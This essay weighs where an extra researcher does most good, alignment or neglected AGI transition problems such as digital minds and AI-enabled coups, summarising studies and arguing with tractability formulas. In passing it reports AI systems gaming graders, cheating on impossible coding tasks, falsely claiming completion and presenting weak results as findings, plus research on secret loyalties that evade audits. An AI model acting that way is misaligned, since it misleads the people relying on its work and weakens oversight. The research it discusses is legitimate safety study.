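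The value of k therefore probably varies widely within alignment. More people could build better tests or check published results fairly quickly. But stopping a model from optimizing for its grader may need an idea nobody has had, and it is hard to predict whether the next recruit would have it.

The findings of 2026 are compatible with alignment being five times more or five times less tractable than the earlier figures assumed, a range wide enough to change the comparison with transition problems. On those figures, a recruit does more good in digital minds than in alignment until about 12 people work on digital minds. That limit rises to 60 if alignment is five times less tractable, and falls to two or three if it is five times more tractable.

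## Whether the neglected problems can use more effort now

The limits of 12 or 60 people for digital minds assume that a newcomer can get started there as easily as in alignment. That isn't true yet, because most transition problems have low absorptive capacity (they can't put many new people to work). This is MacAskill's main caution in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He expects a period in which many people discuss the problems and some do the groundwork, while most pursue other careers and plan to switch later. The situation reminds him of AI takeover risk and biorisk (the danger of engineered pandemics) around 2014.

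His proposal therefore threatens alignment less than the dilution objection implies. Someone who waits for the study of digital minds to mature can do alignment research in the meantime.

The comparison with 2014 is less encouraging about how fast a field can grow. A field that starts with 50 people and grows by 35% a year, which may be how fast AI safety has grown since 2015, has only about 120 people after three years. People can sensibly wait for the field to mature if AGI is a decade away, but if it is three years away, most of those who wait will never switch to the field, and nearly all the useful work will come from the few who start now.

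Money doesn't seem to be the main shortage. An employee of Coefficient Giving commented under MacAskill's post that the funder was open to funding more of his areas than it received applications for, though MacAskill and Trammell say that Coefficient Giving wouldn't want to fund many of them. In the areas it will fund, someone who can start an organisation is far more useful than another donor, and probably more useful than another junior researcher.

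Extra researchers might not be welcome, even if they were free. A researcher on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government, said they wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these areas if the newcomers were mostly consequentialists. They feared that so many people with the same moral outlook would distort the discussion. MacAskill replied that almost nobody else is doing the work, and asked whether it had been bad that effective altruists and their close allies did nearly all the early work on alignment. His reply is fair, but a field with 20 people is easier to distort than one with 600.

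### Dickens's case against direct research

Dickens doubts that research can solve these problems in time, even if people are available to do it. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he lists eight, including AI welfare, permanent mass unemployment, conflict that causes enormous suffering, and moral error. He argues that researchers can't tell how much progress they are making on such problems, and that philosophy has made little progress on similar questions in 300 years. If transformative AI arrives within a decade, he doesn't expect much more progress by then. Most research also addresses only one of the problems, and getting any of them wrong could be catastrophic.

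He considers four alternatives to working on the problems directly.

| Approach | Attraction | Dickens's main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Study which research would help with all the problems at once | Nobody knows the best approach yet | Its value falls quickly, because people eventually have to choose |
| Pause frontier AI | AI companies work on alignment but mostly ignore these problems | A global pause is hard to achieve, and people might not use the time well |
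| Build human-level AI first and use it to help | AI makes researchers more productive | It probably still needs a pause, and AI will get good at AI research before it gets good at philosophy |
| Steer superintelligence towards solving the problems | It might be a better philosopher than any human | Nobody knows how to train it for this, and companies would have to adopt the method |

The last approach is difficult because training requires somebody to judge the answers. Dickens says experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but he doubts they can tell whether Kant is better than Hume. Even an AI that found the right answers might not act on them. Nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

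Dickens prefers a pause, although he doubts that one is achievable or would even help. His point about multiple problems is a decent reason for that preference. If each of the eight problems independently has a 50% chance of going well, and a good future needs all of them to, the chance of a good future is about 0.4%. Raising one problem's chance to 55% adds about 0.04 percentage points, while a pause that raised all eight to 55% would add 0.45, or 11 times as much. But one campaigner has very little chance of bringing about a pause, and some of these problems are survivable. Permanent mass unemployment, for example, would be terrible but need not ruin the long-term future.

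One reader of the essay objected that only moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare are as obscure as Dickens claims, and that the other problems mainly need governance and campaigns. This seems right, since a law requiring human approval before an army of AI systems can attack doesn't depend on settling a 300-year-old philosophical dispute.

Another reader thought that a superintelligence with good values would solve the remaining problems itself. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" to mean either AI that works out what is ethical and does it, or AI that does what people want. He said that almost everybody works on the second kind, which will not protect digital minds if people don't want to protect them.

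### Wei Dai's objection and MacAskill's reply

Wei Dai gave three examples of problems that people may be unable to solve without a decades-long pause. Protecting digital minds may require understanding consciousness. AGI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require an account of what makes philosophical reasoning good, which could take several decades to develop.

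Wei Dai worries that a movement built on these problems would get in the way of a pause, because people tend to be overconfident about their own ideas. Dai learned self-doubt in cryptography, where others soon find the flaw in an idea that seemed secure. But someone with a mistaken theory of digital minds could go a whole career without being corrected.

MacAskill asked why the goal should be to solve the problems, or reduce them to an acceptable level, when expected impact is what matters. He suggested some early ways to reduce the risk of coups, such as auditing models for backdoors and getting agreement that AI should follow the law. He also proposed preparing AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and making sure the most important decision-makers listen to the results.

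Expected impact is the right test for where the next researcher should work. An audit for backdoors could prevent a coup even if nobody ever understands consciousness. But MacAskill's examples of early wins concern coups and partisan AI advisers, not digital minds. For digital minds, his reply relies mostly on help from AI, and Wei Dai objected that an AI may find it easier to game human judgment than to make real philosophical progress. The late version of o3 that did what it supposed its grader wanted makes this worry more credible, since nobody can check a theory of consciousness the way they can check a proof.

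The two also disagree about how much a short pause would achieve, but MacAskill supports slowing AI down and pausing at about human level. Dickens and Wei Dai therefore share much of his diagnosis, but they would put the next unit of effort into slowing AI down instead of into alignment or the transition problems. Someone convinced by the evidence that alignment is crowded could take this position as easily as MacAskill's.

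A pause helps with digital minds only if people use the time to study them. Dickens worries that humans mostly don't care about AI welfare, in which case a ten-year pause might produce very little. A small group that had already worked out the main questions and trained some researchers would make those ten years more valuable. This is a reason for a few people to start now, even if most new recruits should campaign for a pause.

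### Reasons for and against tractability

MacAskill and Trammell point out in the *Supplement* for Forethought that people's desire to survive may make survival easier to work on as well as less neglected. Judging by what Americans pay to reduce their own risk of death, the United States should be willing to spend over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. Campaigners against extinction therefore only have to persuade people that the danger is real, whereas those campaigning for the sensible use of distant galaxies also have to make people care.

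One counterargument is that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. A problem ten times less tractable than the argument's baseline needs about 1,000 times the effort before 10% of it is solved. One doubling of effort would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such easy problems must be rare among those that are also large and neglected. Problems that seem at all tractable therefore often differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100.

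This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the authors' estimate of how much less tractable flourishing is than survival could be as large as the whole range. Their rule also leaves out problems that can't be solved in principle, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems nobody has a plan for attacking, such as time travel. They don't think the parts of flourishing they highlight belong to either group, though Wei Dai might reply that consciousness does.

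The argument for small investments is stronger. If an unexplored problem has a 10% chance of being as tractable as alignment and a 90% chance of being intractable, its expected tractability is still a tenth of alignment's. That may be enough to justify some work if very few people are working on it. The first researchers could also find out which case is true, so others wouldn't have to. Flourishing covers many separate problems, so they are unlikely to all be intractable.

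Some proposals may meet little resistance because hardly anyone has an opinion on them yet. The paper gives the governance of resources outside the solar system as an example. That advantage will probably disappear once those resources are worth fighting over, which is a reason to start early.

Asteroid mining is one of several "baby" versions of later problems that the authors suggest working on now. People already use AI to form opinions, so researchers can study how it misleads them before it becomes far more persuasive. Developers already have to choose what values to give their models, which is a small version of choosing what to align superintelligence with. Researchers working on these problems now have an advantage over alignment researchers in 2014, who had no comparable models to study.

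Even so, the authors say it is often hard to contribute meaningfully to flourishing at the moment. They advise many people to build skills or savings until there are more opportunities, and to stay with better-developed work on existential risk if they are a poor fit for work on flourishing. For now, their argument mostly supports recruiting founders and unusually independent researchers.

### What a few people achieved on AI-enabled coups

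AI-enabled coups are a useful test because a small group has already tried to make progress. In April 2025, three Forethought researchers explained how a few people could use AI to seize power (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-enabled coups*). For example, senior officials in a government or AI project might get exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to build up power until they could stage a coup.

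The report recommended that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, share their best systems with several stakeholders and audit models for secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. It also recommended that governments set principles for their own use of AI, increase oversight of frontier projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

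Other researchers soon took up the subject. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in a model and found that audits rarely detected it, although screening the training data did. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argued that relying on AI for defence would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, particularly if AI began improving itself very quickly.

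In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) examined four defences against backdoors and secret loyalties: securing the systems used to build and run AI, checking training data, testing finished models, and monitoring them in use. They judged all four "significantly underdeveloped" and doubted that market incentives alone would fix this. They proposed, among other things, that the US government find three programme managers to launch research programmes in the area, which could create work for many more people.

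Banerjee and Aarne argue on national security grounds, since a foreign government could also plant a backdoor in a model that American officials use. This gives governments a selfish reason to pay for the defences, which they lack for work on digital minds. Much of the work also suits people who already know machine learning or computer security. Work on preventing coups can therefore absorb more newcomers than work on most other transition problems, but many of them would come from the same pool as alignment researchers.

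Companies and governments have adopted much less than the researchers recommended. The clearest success is at Anthropic. Nine months after the coups report, it published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. That is very close to the kind of rule the researchers wanted, but Anthropic might have written it without the report.

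The rule also has a serious gap. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, the constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military. A model that refuses to help a civilian plan a coup is a much weaker safeguard if the army's version has no such rule.

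Anthropic has tried to limit military use by contract instead. In a dispute with the Pentagon, it proposed terms that would keep a human in the "kill chain", the series of decisions leading to a lethal strike. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) judged that this only partly addresses the threat to democracy. A person approving strikes could refuse an unlawful order, but a leader would need only one person willing to obey, whereas a traditional coup needs thousands.

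Public oversight has made less progress. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), the document recommends internal controls but leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. This falls far short of the oversight Davidson and colleagues wanted.

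The gap matters more if governments are the greater danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future if superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. Most of that risk involves a head of government, while AI company leaders account for about 8 percentage points. These numbers come from gut estimates and a simple model that is itself based on gut estimates. But if they are roughly right, a rule that makes Claude disobey Anthropic addresses the smaller part of the problem, and the exception for military models leaves much of the larger part unaddressed.

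Greenblatt gives a 65% chance of avoiding AI takeover, so a 23% risk afterwards is about 15% overall. On the earlier assumptions, the next alignment researcher would reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.0056 percentage points. Someone working on coups would match that by cutting the 15% risk by about one part in 2,700, if control by so few people is as bad as takeover. If it is half as bad, they would need to cut the risk by one part in 1,300.

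Three people in this field wrote a report that other researchers were building on within about a year, so neither target looks absurdly high. But another similar report would probably achieve less, because the main recommendations already exist and governments have acted on few of them. The field would probably gain more from a lawyer who could get a defence contract to require two suppliers, or an engineer who could make audits for secret loyalties work, than from another person who can explain why coups are dangerous.

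## What companies, governments and AI systems will do anyway

An engineer who builds a reliable audit for secret loyalties does a lot of good if nobody else would have built one. If an AI company would have finished the same tool six months later, the engineer has only brought it forward by six months. The formula V × k / R leaves this out, so anyone who uses it has to estimate replaceability separately.

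Suppose a company's first choice for an alignment post would do 100 units of good a year and the runner-up would do 80. If the first choice accepts, they add 20 units, plus whatever good the runner-up does instead. If the runner-up takes another alignment job, they usually displace somebody else. Since people finishing AI safety fellowships outnumber new jobs by at least eight to one, somebody at the end of this chain probably leaves the field, and the total gain may not be far above 20 units. It will be higher for senior posts, where the runner-up may be much worse or may not exist.

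The same is true of donations. Someone who gives $1 million to a group that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded has, in effect, given $1 million to whatever Coefficient funds next.

### Demand for obedient models and for survival

Companies would do some alignment research even without pressure from altruists, because customers don't want an AI agent that lies about its work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Customers who relied on that code would soon find out, so companies have a strong commercial reason to reduce such behaviour, and their newest models do cheat less.

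Governments may also spend much more. MacAskill and Trammell based their figure of over $1 trillion, for what the United States should pay to avoid a 0.1% risk to everyone in it, on work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley. When the US government decides how much to spend on safety, it values preventing one death at about $10 million, which it bases on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1 percentage point risk of death is worth $10,000 to each person. With about 340 million Americans, avoiding the same risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them is worth

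$10,000 × 340 million = $3.4 trillion

Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but thinks some of the money will probably be spent as the danger becomes more obvious. A thousandth of the full amount would be $3.4 billion, at least two and a half times the estimated yearly cost of employing every dedicated safety worker in the world.

This is a good reason to expect alignment to become less neglected, but it doesn't show when that will happen. By the same arithmetic, survival was worth just as much to Americans in 2015, when perhaps 30 people worked on AI safety. Frightened voters might also demand a pause instead of more research. If the money arrives suddenly, the new teams will need experienced leaders, so people who train in alignment now would be more valuable.

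Most transition problems attract no comparable demand. MacAskill and Trammell make an exception for authoritarian rule, which many people already want to prevent, whether it comes from within the United States or from an authoritarian country that reaches AGI first. This concern might eventually lead governments to fund work on preventing AI-enabled coups. But a head of government is the person most likely to carry out such a coup, and governments may be slow to pay for protection against their own leaders. Others are therefore less likely to do this work than public fear of dictatorship would suggest.

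### The alignment work that companies leave out

The main reply to this is that companies pay for the alignment they can sell. A company loses customers if its model ignores instructions, but it gains little this year from a method that only matters once models are far more capable than people.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the safety research and incentives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to a summary, it identified three approaches that might progress slowly without outside money: model organisms, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Model organisms have since become much less neglected. OpenAI worked with Apollo on the study of reward-seeking, which included three model organisms. Someone who trained for a neglected speciality in 2024 could have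 found a large company already working on it by 2026.

The most direct recent discussion of the split began on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) had met somebody who assumed that much of the safety community was working out how to align superintelligence. They responded with *PSA*, claiming in its original title that almost nobody was working on alignment. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some academics and independent researchers. Most other people in AI safety, they wrote, evaluate models' capabilities, assess risks, work on policy or do other indirect work. They later changed the title to refer to direct work on superintelligence, called the original unnecessarily provocative, and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line.

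The first commenter counted "a few hundred people" doing direct alignment work, including research on supervising stronger models, on honesty and on how models work inside. They thought incremental work on current models would probably help align later ones, but agreed that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists all undervalue methods meant to work at any level of capability. Another commenter pointed out that people working on honesty in commercial models learn a lot about oversight but often don't publish it.

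Part of this disagreement is about what the field needs to achieve. One reader distinguished between methods that would work for an AI of any capability and methods that would work for the first superintelligent systems. The second kind may be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors. If it is enough, many more than a handful of people are working on the core problem.

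Suppose, though, that only 30 of 1,000 alignment researchers work on methods that would scale indefinitely, and that a quarter of the remaining value at stake depends on those methods. With equal tractability, the next person to work on them adds 0.25 × V × k / 30, while the next person in the rest of the field adds 0.75 × V × k / 970. The first person adds about 11 times as much as the second, and about eight times as much as an estimate based on all 1,000 researchers would suggest. Leaving alignment could therefore be a mistake even if the field as a whole is crowded.

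The 30 and the quarter are guesses, and the two kinds of work are probably not equally tractable. Theory is difficult to develop without experiments, and one commenter on *PSA* called theoretical alignment research "in a slump" because it is hard to connect to language models. Another accepted that such theory has a poor record, but argued that the only real experiment is to build a superintelligence, which might kill everyone. If indefinitely scalable methods are less than one-eleventh as tractable as other alignment work, they are the worse choice. But companies would do much of the commercial work anyway, which strengthens the case for the neglected methods.

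Attention to the transition problems is similarly uneven. Anthropic has promised $200 million for the effects of AI on jobs, but nothing similar exists for digital minds. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) found that corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects their effects on users and society. It lists persuasion among the areas that companies consider high-risk but could leave underexplored. A researcher who studies how a released chatbot changes people's political opinions is therefore less likely to duplicate company work than one who studies how to make it follow instructions.

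### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems may also take over some of the work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a test on a problem meant to resemble people supervising superintelligence. A weak model labels training data, some of it wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

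Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel, sharing results and code, and reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The gains didn't transfer reliably. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another leading method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about.

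Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of tasks in August. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed from 26% (flattery) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

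For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $130, while eight hours from one researcher cost $1,200. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, not the processors that trained the models.

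The comparison was also unfair to the people, who couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept this, and treat the result as evidence that agents can search through many more methods than people can. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is an early example of having each model help align its successor, a plan Garriga-Alonso expects to work. But Chen and colleagues warn that their tests only approximate how models behave in real use and that the results may not extend to research that is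 hard to check. Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

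The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research, and they left more than half of the Claude budget unspent. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar results.

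Two papers are a small sample, neither tested alignment research specifically, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work. Stronger models have come out since. But agents with time and money left over didn't notice their work wasn't good enough, which is a serious weakness in a researcher whose results are hard to check.

### Whether people become more or less valuable

If AI agents can do a task for a few dollars an hour, a person who does it adds very little. This applies most clearly to improving scores on known faults, which companies also have the strongest reason to pay for.

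The agents still need something worth improving. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good tests, and there is evidence that people remain useful for designing them. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create tests for AI research agents, and measured how hard the tests were by giving them to Claude Opus 5.

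| Human direction | Test created | Opus 5's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 84.4 |

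Researchers can't learn much about a model's weaknesses from a test it has almost mastered, so the lower scores are more useful. Detailed direction helped much more on one subject than on the other, and each test had only ten tasks. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the instructions rather than the sources. Still, the result fits well with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas didn't help. People in their study had already decided what to measure, and human judgment may matter most in that decision.

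David Africa (2026) reached a similar view in March in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He argued that the hard parts of research are turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter, and he thought AI was unlikely to replace people in this within 18 months. As AI does more of the coding and experiments, he expects the returns to senior researchers with good judgment to rise sharply. That is discouraging for MacAskill's 20-year-old student, because new researchers often learn judgment by doing the work that AI is taking over.

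People might also have to check the results. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that AI researchers could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose three studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If copies of one AI did all three and made the same mistake, the chance could be as high as 20%, and a manager who saw the studies agree would be far too confident.

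Hiring more reviewers is only a partial answer. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks on which human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding how much a test of today's model reveals about a more capable one. Training AI to win human approval also removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they miss. Better methods of oversight are therefore more valuable than extra reviewers.

Suppose a project takes one month of choosing the question and judging the results, and three months of coding and experiments. A researcher can finish three a year. If AI cuts the three months to one week, the same researcher can finish almost ten, about 3.2 times as many. But everybody else has the same tools, and their extra work increases R. The next researcher does 1.6 times as much good as before if AI doubles the total work done on alignment, but only about a third as much if AI increases it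 tenfold.

Computing power could soon limit the number of projects instead. In Chen and colleagues' study, one processor could test 48 methods a day. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for two days, the same processor could run one test in that time rather than 96. When all the processors are busy, another researcher, human or artificial, can help only by choosing better experiments. A donor who pays for more processors, or a manager who gives the safety team a larger share of them, might do more good than an additional researcher.

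*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters have relied on that assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If they are right, an ordinary research project today is highly replaceable, because AI will soon do it faster. But the work may not get done at all if everyone waits for the AI and the forecast is wrong.

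Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that companies will invest heavily in ways to check AI work that people struggle to evaluate, because many kinds of valuable work have this problem. But the solutions may come too late for alignment. A commenter on the essay added that companies can judge capabilities research by revenue and can recover from failures, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgment. Capabilities research might therefore always be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

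### AI labour for the transition problems

AI could help with some transition problems almost as easily as with alignment. For example, researchers can plant secret loyalties in models and score AI agents on how many they find, as Chen and colleagues scored agents on reducing deception. Existing audits rarely detect such loyalties, so there is much room to improve. At the prices Wen and colleagues paid, a five-day attempt would cost less than many researchers earn in a month or two.

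There is no similar score for a theory of consciousness or a proposal to divide up space. An agent asked to work on the rights of digital minds would, like Kirgis and colleagues' agents, have an open question and no reliable way to tell when its answer was good enough. It might also learn to produce whatever its human judges found convincing, as Wei Dai feared.

Companies have less reason to work on the case for giving AI models legal rights than on interpretability or scalable oversight. Interpretability and scalable oversight can help a company sell reliable models, while better arguments for legal rights could make its business more expensive. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates areas of AI research on how easily AI could speed them up, and counts companies' interest in automating an area as one of the factors.

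Detailed human work on who should own distant galaxies looks highly replaceable, since AI may do most of the thinking by the time anyone has to decide. But Forethought argues that early work can change when and how people use advanced AI on these problems. One person could start now by collecting questions about digital minds that experts agree on, writing down what a good answer must include, and testing whether each new model can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. No company seems likely to do this unprompted, and without it nobody would know when to trust an AI's answers to the harder questions.

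## How returns change as a field grows, with a worked comparison

Most of the comparisons so far have used logarithmic returns, which give a neglected problem a large advantage over alignment because doubling a small field takes few people. But some fields make little progress until enough people have joined, and for some problems a partial solution is worth nothing. In those cases the advantage can shrink a great deal or disappear.

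### Why returns are often roughly logarithmic

A research field contains many separate problems, and some are far harder than others. Cotton-Barratt showed why this tends to produce logarithmic returns. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one person-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100, and that solving each one does the same amount of good. If people start with the easiest, the first ten problems take 10 person-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch does as much good as the one before but takes ten times as much work.

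The argument assumes that problems vary enormously in difficulty, that hard problems aren't systematically more valuable than easy ones, and that no single problem is worth far more than the rest. It doesn't require researchers to choose problems well, because Cotton-Barratt also considered people who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In a made-up field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the return by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, because the field was further from running out of problems to solve.

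Returns can also fall faster than this. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case where lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and people pursue the best ones first. Total progress then approaches a ceiling, although the curve looks logarithmic for a long time.

Much alignment research fits Cotton-Barratt's assumptions. Better tests, monitors and training methods are separate projects that vary widely in difficulty, and most are useful even if the others fail. But if a way to supervise superintelligence is worth more than everything else combined, the field's many smaller successes are a poor guide to the value of the next researcher. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Any field with 20 people is near its beginning, so the approximation is least reliable for neglected problems, where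 it gives the highest estimates of an added researcher's value.

### Fields that start slowly

Some fields have S-shaped returns. Early researchers achieve little directly, but they define the questions, found organisations and train other people. Progress speeds up once this groundwork is in place, then slows as the easier problems run out. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* looked for organisations that work on adapting to extreme heat and couldn't find any, so a donor would have had nowhere to send money even though the subject was extremely neglected.

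There is some evidence of this pattern in medicine. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much progress researchers made for a given amount of effort in several industries. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s. The paper suggests that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder.

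A simple S-shaped curve is

share solved = R² / (R² + H²)

where R is the effort so far and H is the effort that solves half the problem. Suppose H is 200 people, treating headcount as the measure of effort.

| People in the field | Share of the problem solved | Added by the next person (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.025 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.098 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.25 |
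| 600 | 90% | 0.03 |

One more person adds about three times as much to a field of 100 people as to a field of 20. If returns were logarithmic, that person would add a fifth as much to the larger field as to the smaller one.

This understates what the early researchers contribute if others will follow them. The formula depends only on total effort, so if one of the first 20 people had stayed away, a field that later reached 100 would have 99 instead, and at that size each person adds a lot. If the field never grows past 20, the same person adds very little. Someone who joins a small field with S-shaped returns is therefore betting that it will grow before AGI arrives.

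*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) examines a similar bet within AI safety, comparing work that would help if AGI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it took 20 to 70 years. When a problem has a deadline and extra work now doesn't affect how much other people do, the value of that work depends on the total effort before the deadline, including future effort. A late AGI would leave time for much more work, so an extra year spent preparing for it would count for less.

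Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If adding 1% to a field's past effort keeps its total 1% larger from then on, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had. He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians. They thought early AGI was 0.22 times as likely as late AGI and that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it. They also expected the late problem to get ten times as much work in total as the early one, and thought it had already had three times as much.

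If work doesn't attract more work, effort on early AGI is 3.3 times as valuable as effort on late AGI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). If work does attract more work, the ratio falls to 0.66 (0.22 × 3), so effort on late AGI is more valuable. The same estimates therefore support opposite choices, depending on whether current researchers attract later ones. This matters a lot for digital minds, where much of the case for joining now is the need to build the field.

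### Problems that pay only when somebody solves them

When a problem has a threshold, effort produces nothing until the problem is completely solved. Another commenter on the tractability article gave Covid vaccines as an example. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, because nobody could vaccinate billions of people for that amount, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made one. The commenter added that early spending can still be valuable if it encourages the later spending.

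Researchers rarely know where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt modelled this by giving each problem a fixed difficulty and asking what returns people should expect when they can't estimate that difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough test is whether they would give any tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. If not, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving the problem, so expected returns are roughly logarithmic even though the problem will either be solved or not.

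Some knowledge of the problem can change this. If we know that a solution requires 1,000 person-years of routine work, the first 999 can't complete it. If we already know a slow method that takes 100,000 person-years, the chance of success jumps once that much work is done. Neither alignment nor the study of digital minds has a known slow method, so starting from ignorance is reasonable for both.

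Whether a threshold is the right model depends on the project. An audit that catches half of all secret loyalties probably does about half as much good as one that catches them all, so work on AI-enabled coups doesn't need a complete solution to be useful. But half a theory of consciousness may be no use to someone deciding which AI systems can suffer. Alignment includes both kinds of work, because monitoring can improve gradually, while a method for controlling superintelligence might have to work almost perfectly.

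### What happened as other fields grew

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Doubling computer chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. Cotton was an exception on one of their two measures, which showed productivity rising by 1.3% a year.

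They summarise the pattern with the equation

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the density of chips, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time gives A^β = αβR plus a constant, where R is all the research so far. Once R is large, this is approximately

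ln(A) = (1/β) × ln(R) + constant

So the equation implies logarithmic returns, provided that each doubling of A counts as the same amount of progress.

| Field | Annual fall in research productivity | β | Effect of doubling all past research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | Density doubles five times |
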